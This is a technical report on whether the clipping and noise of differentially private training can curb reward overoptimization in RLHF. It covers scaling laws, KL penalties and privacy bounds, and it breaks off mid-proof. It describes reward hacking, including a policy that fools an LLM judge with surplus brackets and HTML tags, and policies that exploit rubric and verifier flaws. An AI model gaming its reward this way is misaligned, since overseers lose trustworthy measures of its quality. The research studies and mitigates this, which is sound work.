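# Can the noise and clipping of private training limit reward overoptimization?

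## What reward overoptimization and private training are

Reward overoptimization happens when training keeps raising a model's score on some measure while the quality behind that measure gets worse. It is a familiar problem with language models because developers train them against a learned reward, which is an imperfect estimate of human judgement. Differentially private training was developed separately, to protect personal data. It fits a model to sensitive records so that nobody can reliably work out from the finished model whether a particular record was in the data. The standard method limits the size of each example's gradient, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to every update. These changes might also make the optimizer worse at exploiting errors in a learned reward.

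### Training on preferences

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline as three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has only learned to continue text and train it on prompts paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of adding more questions. This fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, the model that the rest of the pipeline trains. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy.

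The second stage turns human choices into a number. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. Write Δ for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The probability of that choice is then

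1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 4 means little by itself. The first-stage model usually wrote the responses being compared, so the reward model's training data contains little of the odd text a heavily trained policy can produce.

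In the third stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, the update for one response is the gradient of its log-probability times the amount by which its score beats a baseline, such as the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

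maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the averages are over prompts and the policy's responses. KL divergence, measured in nats, is the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A response 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference contributes about 3 nats, which at λ = 0.1 subtracts 0.3 from the reward. According to Lambert, most implementations still used this penalty as of 2026.

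OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose training method others copied, on about 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts with compared responses in the second, and 31,000 prompts in the third.

### A score that rises while the model gets worse

The policy learns to raise a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is what the proxy is meant to measure, such as how useful people find an answer. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward falls.

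*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of overoptimization in small Qwen2.5 language models trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The main part of the reward came from a judge, a second language model that scored each answer for correctness from 1 to 5 and had the right answer in its prompt. Without a KL penalty or any substitute for one, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to add surplus brackets and new HTML tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high scores. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of the test problems before this training and 1.9% after it.

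The true reward in that experiment was easy to check because each problem has a known answer. Summaries and advice can't be checked this way, so experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train the policy against a weaker reward model. They then plot gold reward against KL divergence, and some have fitted scaling laws to the rise and fall in gold reward.

Overoptimization resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score just as well on new prompts as on old ones, because the measure itself is flawed and the brackets raise the judge's score there too. This distinction matters for private training because its guarantee concerns what a model retains about single records, a problem much closer to overfitting.

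### What differential privacy guarantees

The recipe for private training used here goes back to Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They call two datasets adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any adjacent datasets d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

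Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output is the trained model. Let S be the set of models that would complete some sentence with Maria's phone number. If Maria's record is in the data, the chance that training produces such a model is at most e^ε times the chance without her record, plus δ. The factor e^ε is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, so the guarantee, read literally, goes from strict to loose as ε grows. The δ term allows for a small probability that the bound fails, and Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ below one divided by the number of records. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows the training method and controls all the other records.

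The definition of a record depends on the stage of the pipeline. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) made all three stages private in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. In their work, a first-stage record is a prompt with a reference answer, a second-stage record is a prompt with two responses and a person's choice between them, and a third-stage record is only a prompt. They assume that each user contributes to just one of the three datasets.

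The effect of private training on overoptimization depends heavily on which stage is private. Clipping and noise in the second stage change the reward model and may well make it less accurate. The hope of limiting overoptimization rests on the third stage, where they change how the policy is optimized against a fixed proxy reward.

### One step of private training

The method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. One step is

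θ ← θ − (η/B) [Σ clip(g_i, C) + N(0, σ²C²I)],

where clip(g, C) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).

Here θ is the model's parameters, η the learning rate, B the batch size, and g_i the gradient of the loss on example i alone. For a policy, the loss is the negative of the penalized reward. N(0, σ²C²I) is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, independent for each parameter.

Each step begins by drawing a random batch, which includes each record with the same small probability q. This sampling adds privacy because any given record is left out of most steps. Training then computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch, whereas ordinary training needs only their average. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradients have no natural upper limit on their length, so one unusual record could otherwise change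 their sum by any amount. Clipping ensures that adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C.

The noise is meant to hide the contribution of any one record, which clipping caps at C. The noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation in each parameter to C. Dividing the noisy sum by the batch size B gives a noisy average, in which the noise per parameter has standard deviation σC/B, so larger batches mean less noise per step. Raising C raises both the cap and the noise, which leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged but can change the training a great deal.

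Every step leaks a little, and a privacy accountant, a procedure for adding up the losses, gives the total. Abadi and colleagues proved that, for ε below a certain limit, T steps satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

σ ≥ c q √(T log(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant c. In their example each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training lasts 10,000 steps. Their accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the very same run. Nothing about the training differs between those two figures, only the tightness of the proof. So ε is a poor dial for studying overoptimization. The quantities that act on the policy are σ, C, B, the learning rate and the number of steps, and two runs with equal ε can differ in all of them.

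### Three operations called clipping

Preference training already involves clipping, of two kinds that have nothing to do with privacy.

One belongs to PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Wu and colleagues adapted for their third stage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to take several updates from the same batch of samples without wrecking the policy. For each sampled action (in a language model, each token, a word or piece of a word), PPO computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With A for the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected, the objective for that action is

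min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A).

Suppose a good token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it. Once its probability passes 0.12, the objective is flat and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. For a bad token, the same happens below 0.08. Schulman and colleagues call the 0.2 that sets these limits ε, which is unrelated to the ε of privacy. The clip steadies training. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty.

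PPO's clip removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside a set range, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that it does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence. The ratio's reference policy also resets with every new batch, so a token whose probability grew by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten rounds would end up 6.2 times as likely. If the optimizer takes only one update per batch, as in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip never acts.

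In whole-batch clipping, which is simpler, the optimizer averages the gradients of all the examples and scales the average down if it exceeds a threshold. This prevents the occasional very large step, and Abadi and colleagues note that it is usually enough when privacy is not a concern. Whole-batch clipping did not stop the maths policy from fooling its judge. Ackermann and colleagues used it with a threshold of 1.0 in all of those runs, including the one that ended at 1.9% accuracy.

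DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging, and this order can change the direction of the update. Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, 99 gradients have length 0.5 and point the same way, while one has length 100 and points the opposite way. Their average has length 0.505 and points in the outlier's direction. Clipping that average at 1.0 leaves it unchanged, because its length is under the limit. Per-example clipping at C = 1 cuts the outlier to length 1 and leaves the other gradients alone, so the average has length 0.485 and points in the majority's direction.

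The privacy guarantee needs per-example clipping. With the same numbers, deleting the outlier but still dividing by 100 shifts the average of the per-example clipped gradients by 0.01, which modest noise can hide. With whole-batch clipping, the same deletion reverses the update's direction, and only noise about as large as the update could hide that. PPO's ratio clip doesn't limit the length of a gradient. Of the three operations, only per-example clipping, combined with noise calibrated to C, gives differential privacy in DP-SGD.

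### The idea under test

The argument for a side benefit runs roughly as follows. A response that fools the reward model may earn an unusually high score and therefore a large gradient, and per-example clipping cuts large gradients. A trick that depends on a precise combination of odd tokens may also be hard to learn when every update carries noise. Both steps are plausible, though a rare and excellent response can produce a large gradient too. The idea contains three separate claims, in rising order of strength:

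1. Noise and clipping slow optimization. After the same number of steps, the policy has gained less proxy reward.
2. Noise and clipping make training end nearer the best stopping point, where the true reward peaks.
3. Noise and clipping give more true reward than ordinary training does at the same KL divergence, or at the same proxy reward.

Claim 1 is modest, since a smaller learning rate also slows optimization. Claim 2 depends on how long the run is. Suppose an ordinary run's true reward peaks at 1.0 after 500 steps, at 20 nats, and falls to 0.4 by step 2,000, at 80 nats. A noisy run that reaches only 25 nats by step 2,000, with a true reward of 0.95, ends much nearer the peak. But the ordinary run may also have scored 0.95 when it passed 25 nats, in which case a developer could have had an equally good policy sooner by stopping it there. And if both runs had ended at step 500, the noisy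 one might have been undertrained. Claim 2 could still have practical value, because developers often cannot observe the true reward and so do not know when to stop, though a KL penalty or a lower learning rate might work just as well.

Claim 3 would need the noisy run to score, say, 1.1 at 25 nats. The claim is about the reward–KL frontier, which is the highest true reward that a method reaches at each value of KL divergence. Moving more slowly along the same curve does not raise that frontier. The two comparisons in claim 3, at equal KL divergence and at equal proxy reward, can disagree. Noise may push the policy away from the reference policy in directions that raise neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. Such a policy would look bad at equal KL divergence but might look good at equal proxy reward, so a fair test has to report both comparisons.

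## How true reward rises and then falls as a policy is optimized

To judge whether noise and clipping improve on ordinary training, we need to know how the true reward changes in ordinary training as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later work builds on their measurements.

### A gold model in place of people

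Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally built for InstructGPT, because human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They collected 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the one the gold model scored higher in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters and a few had 6 billion. They shifted the proxy and gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero on both, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

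They used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO (without a KL penalty in most runs) and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy. It generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the selected response at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score for a single prompt can change erratically with n, and at n = 30,000 the selected response was a passable answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The laws below describe averages over many prompts.

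### The two laws and the peak

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of D, the square root of the KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported that reward grows almost linearly in D during training. This is expected early in training, because a small parameter change Δ raises the reward roughly in proportion to its size. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the KL divergence for such a change as about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's outputs. Doubling a small change therefore roughly doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL divergence, which doubles D.

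With R for the gain in gold reward, the fitted laws are

best-of-n: R = D(a − bD)

reinforcement learning: R = D(a − b log D).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how well the reward rises and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used log n − (n − 1)/n as the divergence, which is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, so the real divergence may be smaller.

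The best-of-n law is better supported than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law's form from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the law predicted the results well. They chose the reinforcement learning law's form after seeing the data, then checked that a fit to the early part of a run extrapolated to the later part. The reinforcement learning law also cannot be right very close to D = 0, where its slope is infinite.

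The reinforcement-learning law gives the best stopping point directly. Its slope is a − b log D − b, and setting that to zero gives

log D* = a/b − 1.

Substituting D* into the law gives a peak reward of bD*. With the illustrative (not fitted) values a = 1 and b = 0.4, log D* = 1.5, so D* ≈ 4.5. The KL divergence there is about 20 nats, and the peak reward is about 1.8. At 2D*, the reward falls to about 1.1.

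| Distance from the reference policy | KL divergence (nats) | True reward | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of D* | 5 | 1.5 | 85% |
| D* | 20 | 1.8 | 100% |
| twice D* | 80 | 1.1 | 61% |
| 2.72 times D* | 148 | 0 | 0% |

The last column doesn't depend on a and b, because at c times the best distance the law gives c(1 − log c) of the peak reward. Stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the peak reward, while going twice the best distance loses 39%, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak lies does better to risk stopping short of it than going past it. Without a penalty, KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so D grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run twice as long as it should be would therefore end near the third row of the table, and anything that halved its pace, whether noise, clipping or a lower learning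 rate, would have prevented the loss of reward.

### Why the reward falls

Larger proxies had smaller b, while a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. In the worked example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the reward at the peak from 1.8 to 3.1. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

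Simple measurement error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for high noise, so the gain in true reward would be only a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the combined variance of the true reward and the noise. True reward would therefore still rise as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep favouring length well beyond the point where it helps.

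For noise or clipping to prevent this, they would have to hold the policy back from these unfamiliar responses more than from good ones.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several penalty strengths. At a given KL divergence, the penalized policies reached a higher proxy reward, but their gold reward did not measurably improve. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence.

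This result can be reconciled with the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where human ratings were poor at λ = 0 and λ = 2 and best around 0.01 to 0.02. That paper compared finished policies, each trained with a different λ, and a well-chosen λ can make a run finish near the peak without raising the peak. The human ratings therefore bear on claim 2 (ending nearer the best stopping point), while the gold-model result bears on claim 3 (more true reward at the same divergence).

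Gao and colleagues thought their result on KL penalties might be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which were mostly defaults. PPO also already restrains each update somewhat. Later studies revisit the result by comparing KL penalties with regularization in the optimizer. The original study used only two policy sizes and one main collection of prompts, though a second question-answering set-up gave similar-looking curves. Its gold model and proxies shared an architecture and may have shared mistakes. A gold model also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

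### The same shape without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on human comparisons without a reward model, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of λ, which in these methods also sets how tightly the policy stays near the reference. Instead of gold reward, they used a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

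Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The runs with the loosest constraint peaked after only 25% of the data, well before any example was repeated. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao's reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in D, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as Gao's law. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in Gao's law, and the exact figures in the table above are less reliable than their general pattern.

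A policy trained with DPO can go wrong even without a reward model to exploit, because very different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible responses, where the data contain only two contradictory comparisons between the first two. DPO's loss is then equally low for a policy that splits its probability evenly between those two and for one that always gives the third, which appears in no comparison.

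More recent experiments show the fall in other settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept climbing almost to the end. With a stronger checker, the benchmark score was still rising at the last checkpoint. True reward can also fall when it is measured exactly rather than by an imperfect gold model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured it with an exact checker and found that it fell from 0.731 to 0.667 over 150 steps of training against a flawed proxy, while the proxy reward was 0.940.

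True reward doesn't always fall, though. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the proxy across a large set of small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, and found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments. Some runs also end before the peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of proxy judges and rated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses. Extra restraint would have hurt those policies, but it might have helped in another of their runs, where the rating had dropped from 803 to 501 by step 460.

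### How much reward the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

They derive it from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Somebody compares M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards. The reference policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns the average. A new policy chooses after seeing the comparisons, and its expected gain over the average satisfies

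gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. One bound uses divergence. Very high rewards are rare under the reference policy, and making a rare event common increases the KL divergence from that policy. A standard inequality then gives gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2 for every t > 0. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

The bound from data depends on the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. Even with the exact rewards of all the compared responses, a policy could do no better than pick the best relevant one, or an uncompared response if all the relevant ones were below average. The best of m normal draws beats the average by at most s√(2 log m) in expectation.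 The option of picking an uncompared response adds one to the count, so the bound uses m = 1 + 2pM.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. If the labels are accurate, comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K relevant responses and picks the highest-ranked one, which keeps it within the divergence budget. When both K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons in which each was preferred, and the errors average out as the number of responses grows.

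For example, suppose s = 1, p = 1% and M = 300,000. The logarithm is 8.7, so the ceiling is 4.2 standard deviations. Increasing the divergence budget beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 4.3.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses that it had labelled. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward reached by optimizing against each proxy, using both best-of-n and tilting. Tilting reweights the responses in proportion to an exponential of their proxy score, which imitates the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty.

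With accurate labels, √log M explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2%, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M 57%. The difference between the first two is negligible, but √log M did significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, √log M explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The data are therefore convincing evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish very fast, but weaker evidence that the formula needs the square root.

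Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the law could partly reflect the variety of prompts rather than just the number of comparisons. They also measured what a proxy can pick out from a fixed pool of responses and did not train a policy, so their experiment doesn't show what happens during training.

The theorem still limits what private training can achieve. Noise and clipping in the policy stage add no information about which responses people prefer, and the upper bound already covers policies that act at random. Within the model, then, no amount of noise can raise the true reward above the bound set by the comparisons. Claim 3 requires ordinary training to fall short of that bound, and it probably does. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n,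 for both optimization and overoptimization. A better optimizer therefore seems possible, but experiments are needed to show whether noise and clipping produce one.

### A frontier test for noise and clipping

We can test whether noise and clipping limit overoptimization by plotting true reward against D with and without them. The plot doesn't include training time, so an optimizer that is only slower traces the same curve.

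Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a simple version of the slow case, in which a policy is trained against an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They model training as a continuous process, the limit of ever smaller steps without randomness. If the checker's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up but the rate of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%. In this limit, the reward and the starting point determine the policy's whole path, and a smaller learning rate only makes the policy move along it more slowly. Per-example clipping can change the direction of the update, so it could move the policy off that path.

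Changing the path a policy takes during optimization doesn't ensure a better one. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without losing correct ones. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers leaves the training record unchanged, and any update that helped before the swap does harm after it. Noise and clipping use no information beyond that record, so they can't provide this guarantee, though they may help with some reward models.

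*Direct Preference Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, measures the frontier of true reward against KL divergence. It compares 22 runs that use different methods and different degrees of restraint, with both quantities measured every 100 steps. DPO achieved more true reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself, so changing the method can raise the curve, though it may not. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports nearly identical curves for PPO and a quite different algorithm, although it plots a reward model's score and the true reward might have differed. The divergence also needs careful measurement because estimates from a handful of sampled responses are noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers an unbiased estimator that is never noisier than the usual one.

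KL divergence is a poor yardstick for comparing noisy training with ordinary training, however well one measures it. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different optimizers, because of the kind of drift mentioned earlier, which changes neither reward (a later section works out how much divergence noise adds). To see how large the error can be, go back to the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4, and suppose that noise adds divergence without touching either reward:

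- Before the peak, a policy at 4 nats has a true reward of 1.45. Noise adds 5 nats. Ordinary training at 9 nats reaches 1.68, so the noisy policy looks worse than it is.
- After the peak, a policy at 36 nats has a true reward of 1.70. Noise adds 28 nats. Ordinary training at 64 nats has dropped to 1.35, so the noisy policy appears to have beaten overoptimization.

The apparent success after the peak is the more dangerous error because it looks just like the effect that claim 3 predicts. Comparing true reward at equal proxy reward exposes the error. The added noise changed neither score, so the noisy policy falls exactly on the ordinary curve when true reward is plotted against proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on this plot than when plotted against KL divergence, where they look very different.

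Comparing runs at equal proxy reward can also mislead. In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the true reward, so it matched ordinary training at equal divergence and did worse at equal proxy reward. A gain at equal proxy reward can still be informative. When Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, the proxy reward ended up about where a weaker penalty would have put it, but the true reward was significantly higher. Claim 3 would be convincing if noisy runs had higher true reward in both comparisons. A lead only at equal divergence could be the artefact described above, while a lead only at equal proxy reward would mean that the policy had higher true reward for its proxy score but had also drifted further from the reference.

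Clipping shortens large gradients, so a clipped run may do better simply because it took smaller steps. The ordinary runs should therefore include several lower learning rates, and the private runs should be compared with the best true reward that any ordinary run achieves at each divergence. Both groups need the same number of runs, because the best of twenty runs will usually beat the best of five by luck alone. Testing clipping without noise, noise with a clipping threshold too high to affect the gradients, and both together would show which of the two is responsible for any gain.

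Early stopping is the other necessary control. For claim 3, saving checkpoints throughout each ordinary run is enough. Claim 2 is about where training ends when nobody can see the true reward, so the noisy run has to beat an ordinary run whose stopping rule doesn't use the true reward either. A fixed limit on KL divergence is the simplest such rule, and better ones exist. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability the policy assigned to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in context. That measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores in all four of their main runs. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector flagged reward hacking produced higher win rates than a KL penalty did with the same reward model. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for their small environments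 that provably avoids the fall in true reward.

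## What a privacy guarantee does and does not limit

The guarantee of differential privacy limits one kind of error in a reward model, but most overoptimization seems to come from another kind. A developer therefore can't limit overoptimization just by picking a small ε and relying on the guarantee, which is why the experiments described above are needed.

### Accidents of the data and shared errors

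Suppose a reward model overrates answers that mention Lisbon. This might be because, by chance, the better answer mentioned Lisbon in a handful of comparisons. If the developers collected new comparisons from the same raters, this error would probably disappear and a different chance error would appear.

A reward model might overrate long answers because most raters pick the longer of two equally good ones. A new set of comparisons would contain the same preference, so a new reward model trained on it would make the same error. Errors that come from the reward model's design, such as a tendency to extrapolate a preference for length too far, would also return. Both kinds are shared errors, meaning that they are common to every reward model trained in that way.

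Differential privacy is meant to allow a model to learn patterns shared across many people's records. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but the study has not violated the smoker's privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without that person's record. The raters' preference for length is also a shared pattern, so a private reward model can learn it too.

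Privacy noise has little effect on such a pattern. Suppose the longer answer won 60,000 of 100,000 comparisons. A standard way to publish that count privately is to add Laplace noise with standard deviation √2/ε. At ε = 1, the noise is typically one or two comparisons. Even at ε = 0.01, which is extremely strict, it is typically about 141 comparisons, or 0.14 percentage points, so the published share is still about 60%.

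### How privacy limits overfitting

Privacy does much more against accidents of the data. The theory comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what goes wrong when people choose their questions after looking at the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider a private procedure that receives n records, drawn independently from some population, and outputs a function φ that gives every record a value between 0 and 1. For a reward model, φ could be 1 for each comparison that the model ranks wrongly and 0 for the others, so that the average of φ is an error rate. In expectation, the error rates on the training records and on the whole population differ by at most

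e^ε − 1 + δ.

The proof replaces one training record x with a fresh one before training. The resulting model is not trained on x, so its expected error on x equals its expected error on the population. Because the original and altered datasets differ in only one record, the privacy guarantee ensures that the expected error on x in either case is at most e^ε times that in the other, plus δ. Since errors can't exceed 1, this gives the bound. The same argument applies to every training record, so the bound also holds for their average error.

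The bound is about 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 65 at ε = 0.5. Above ε = 0.69 it exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out. Under this report's definition of adjacent datasets, that threshold drops to ε ≈ 0.35, because replacing a record means removing one and adding another, which counts as two changes. A model trained at ε = 8 may generalize well, but this theorem can't explain why.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability rather than on average. About 5,300 records and ε ≤ 0.05, with δ = 0, are enough to be 95% sure that the two error rates are within 10 points of each other. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) later gave a simpler proof with the best possible dependence on the main quantities.

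Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, get a related result by measuring information. Imagine an analyst who computes many averages, each over n records, and reports the one that looks most interesting. With s for the noise in a single record, the reported average overstates the true value by at most

s √(2I/n)

in expectation, where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's choice and the noise in the averages. For example, suppose 1,000 equally good chatbots each get 400 ratings, with s = 1. Choosing the top scorer uses log 1,000 = 6.9 nats of information, so its average is inflated by at most 0.19. Choosing at random among the ten top scorers uses only 4.6 nats, and the limit falls to 0.15.

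This is a precedent for the idea that randomness can curb excessive selection, and Aouad and colleagues trace the √K in their scaling law to Russo and Zou's work. Privacy can also limit the mutual information between the data and the output. According to *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016), a guarantee with δ = 0 bounds this information, but one with δ above zero does so only if the records are independent.

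Neither result covers shared errors, for two reasons. The first is that Russo and Zou define noise as whatever changes when somebody collects the data again, and signal as whatever stays the same. The raters' preference for length stays the same, so it counts as signal, and a procedure can use any amount of information about it without increasing I.

The other reason is that both theorems compare a sample with the population it came from. Here the population consists of comparisons between responses generated by the reference policy. If ε is small enough, a private reward model that ranks 70% of its training pairs correctly should also rank about 70% of new pairs from that population correctly. But the theorems don't apply to the unfamiliar responses that a heavily optimized policy produces, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to those responses.

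### The same ε for any amount of optimization

There is a more direct way to see that the guarantee cannot limit overoptimization. Suppose developers train a reward model on private comparisons with an (ε, δ) guarantee, and then optimize a policy against it on public prompts. The policy automatically has the same guarantee. The argument, known as post-processing, goes as follows:

1. Fix everything else about the policy stage: the prompts, the reference policy, λ, the number of steps and the random seed. The final policy is now a function F of the reward model alone.
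2. Take any set U of possible final policies. Let S be the set of reward models that F turns into a policy in U.
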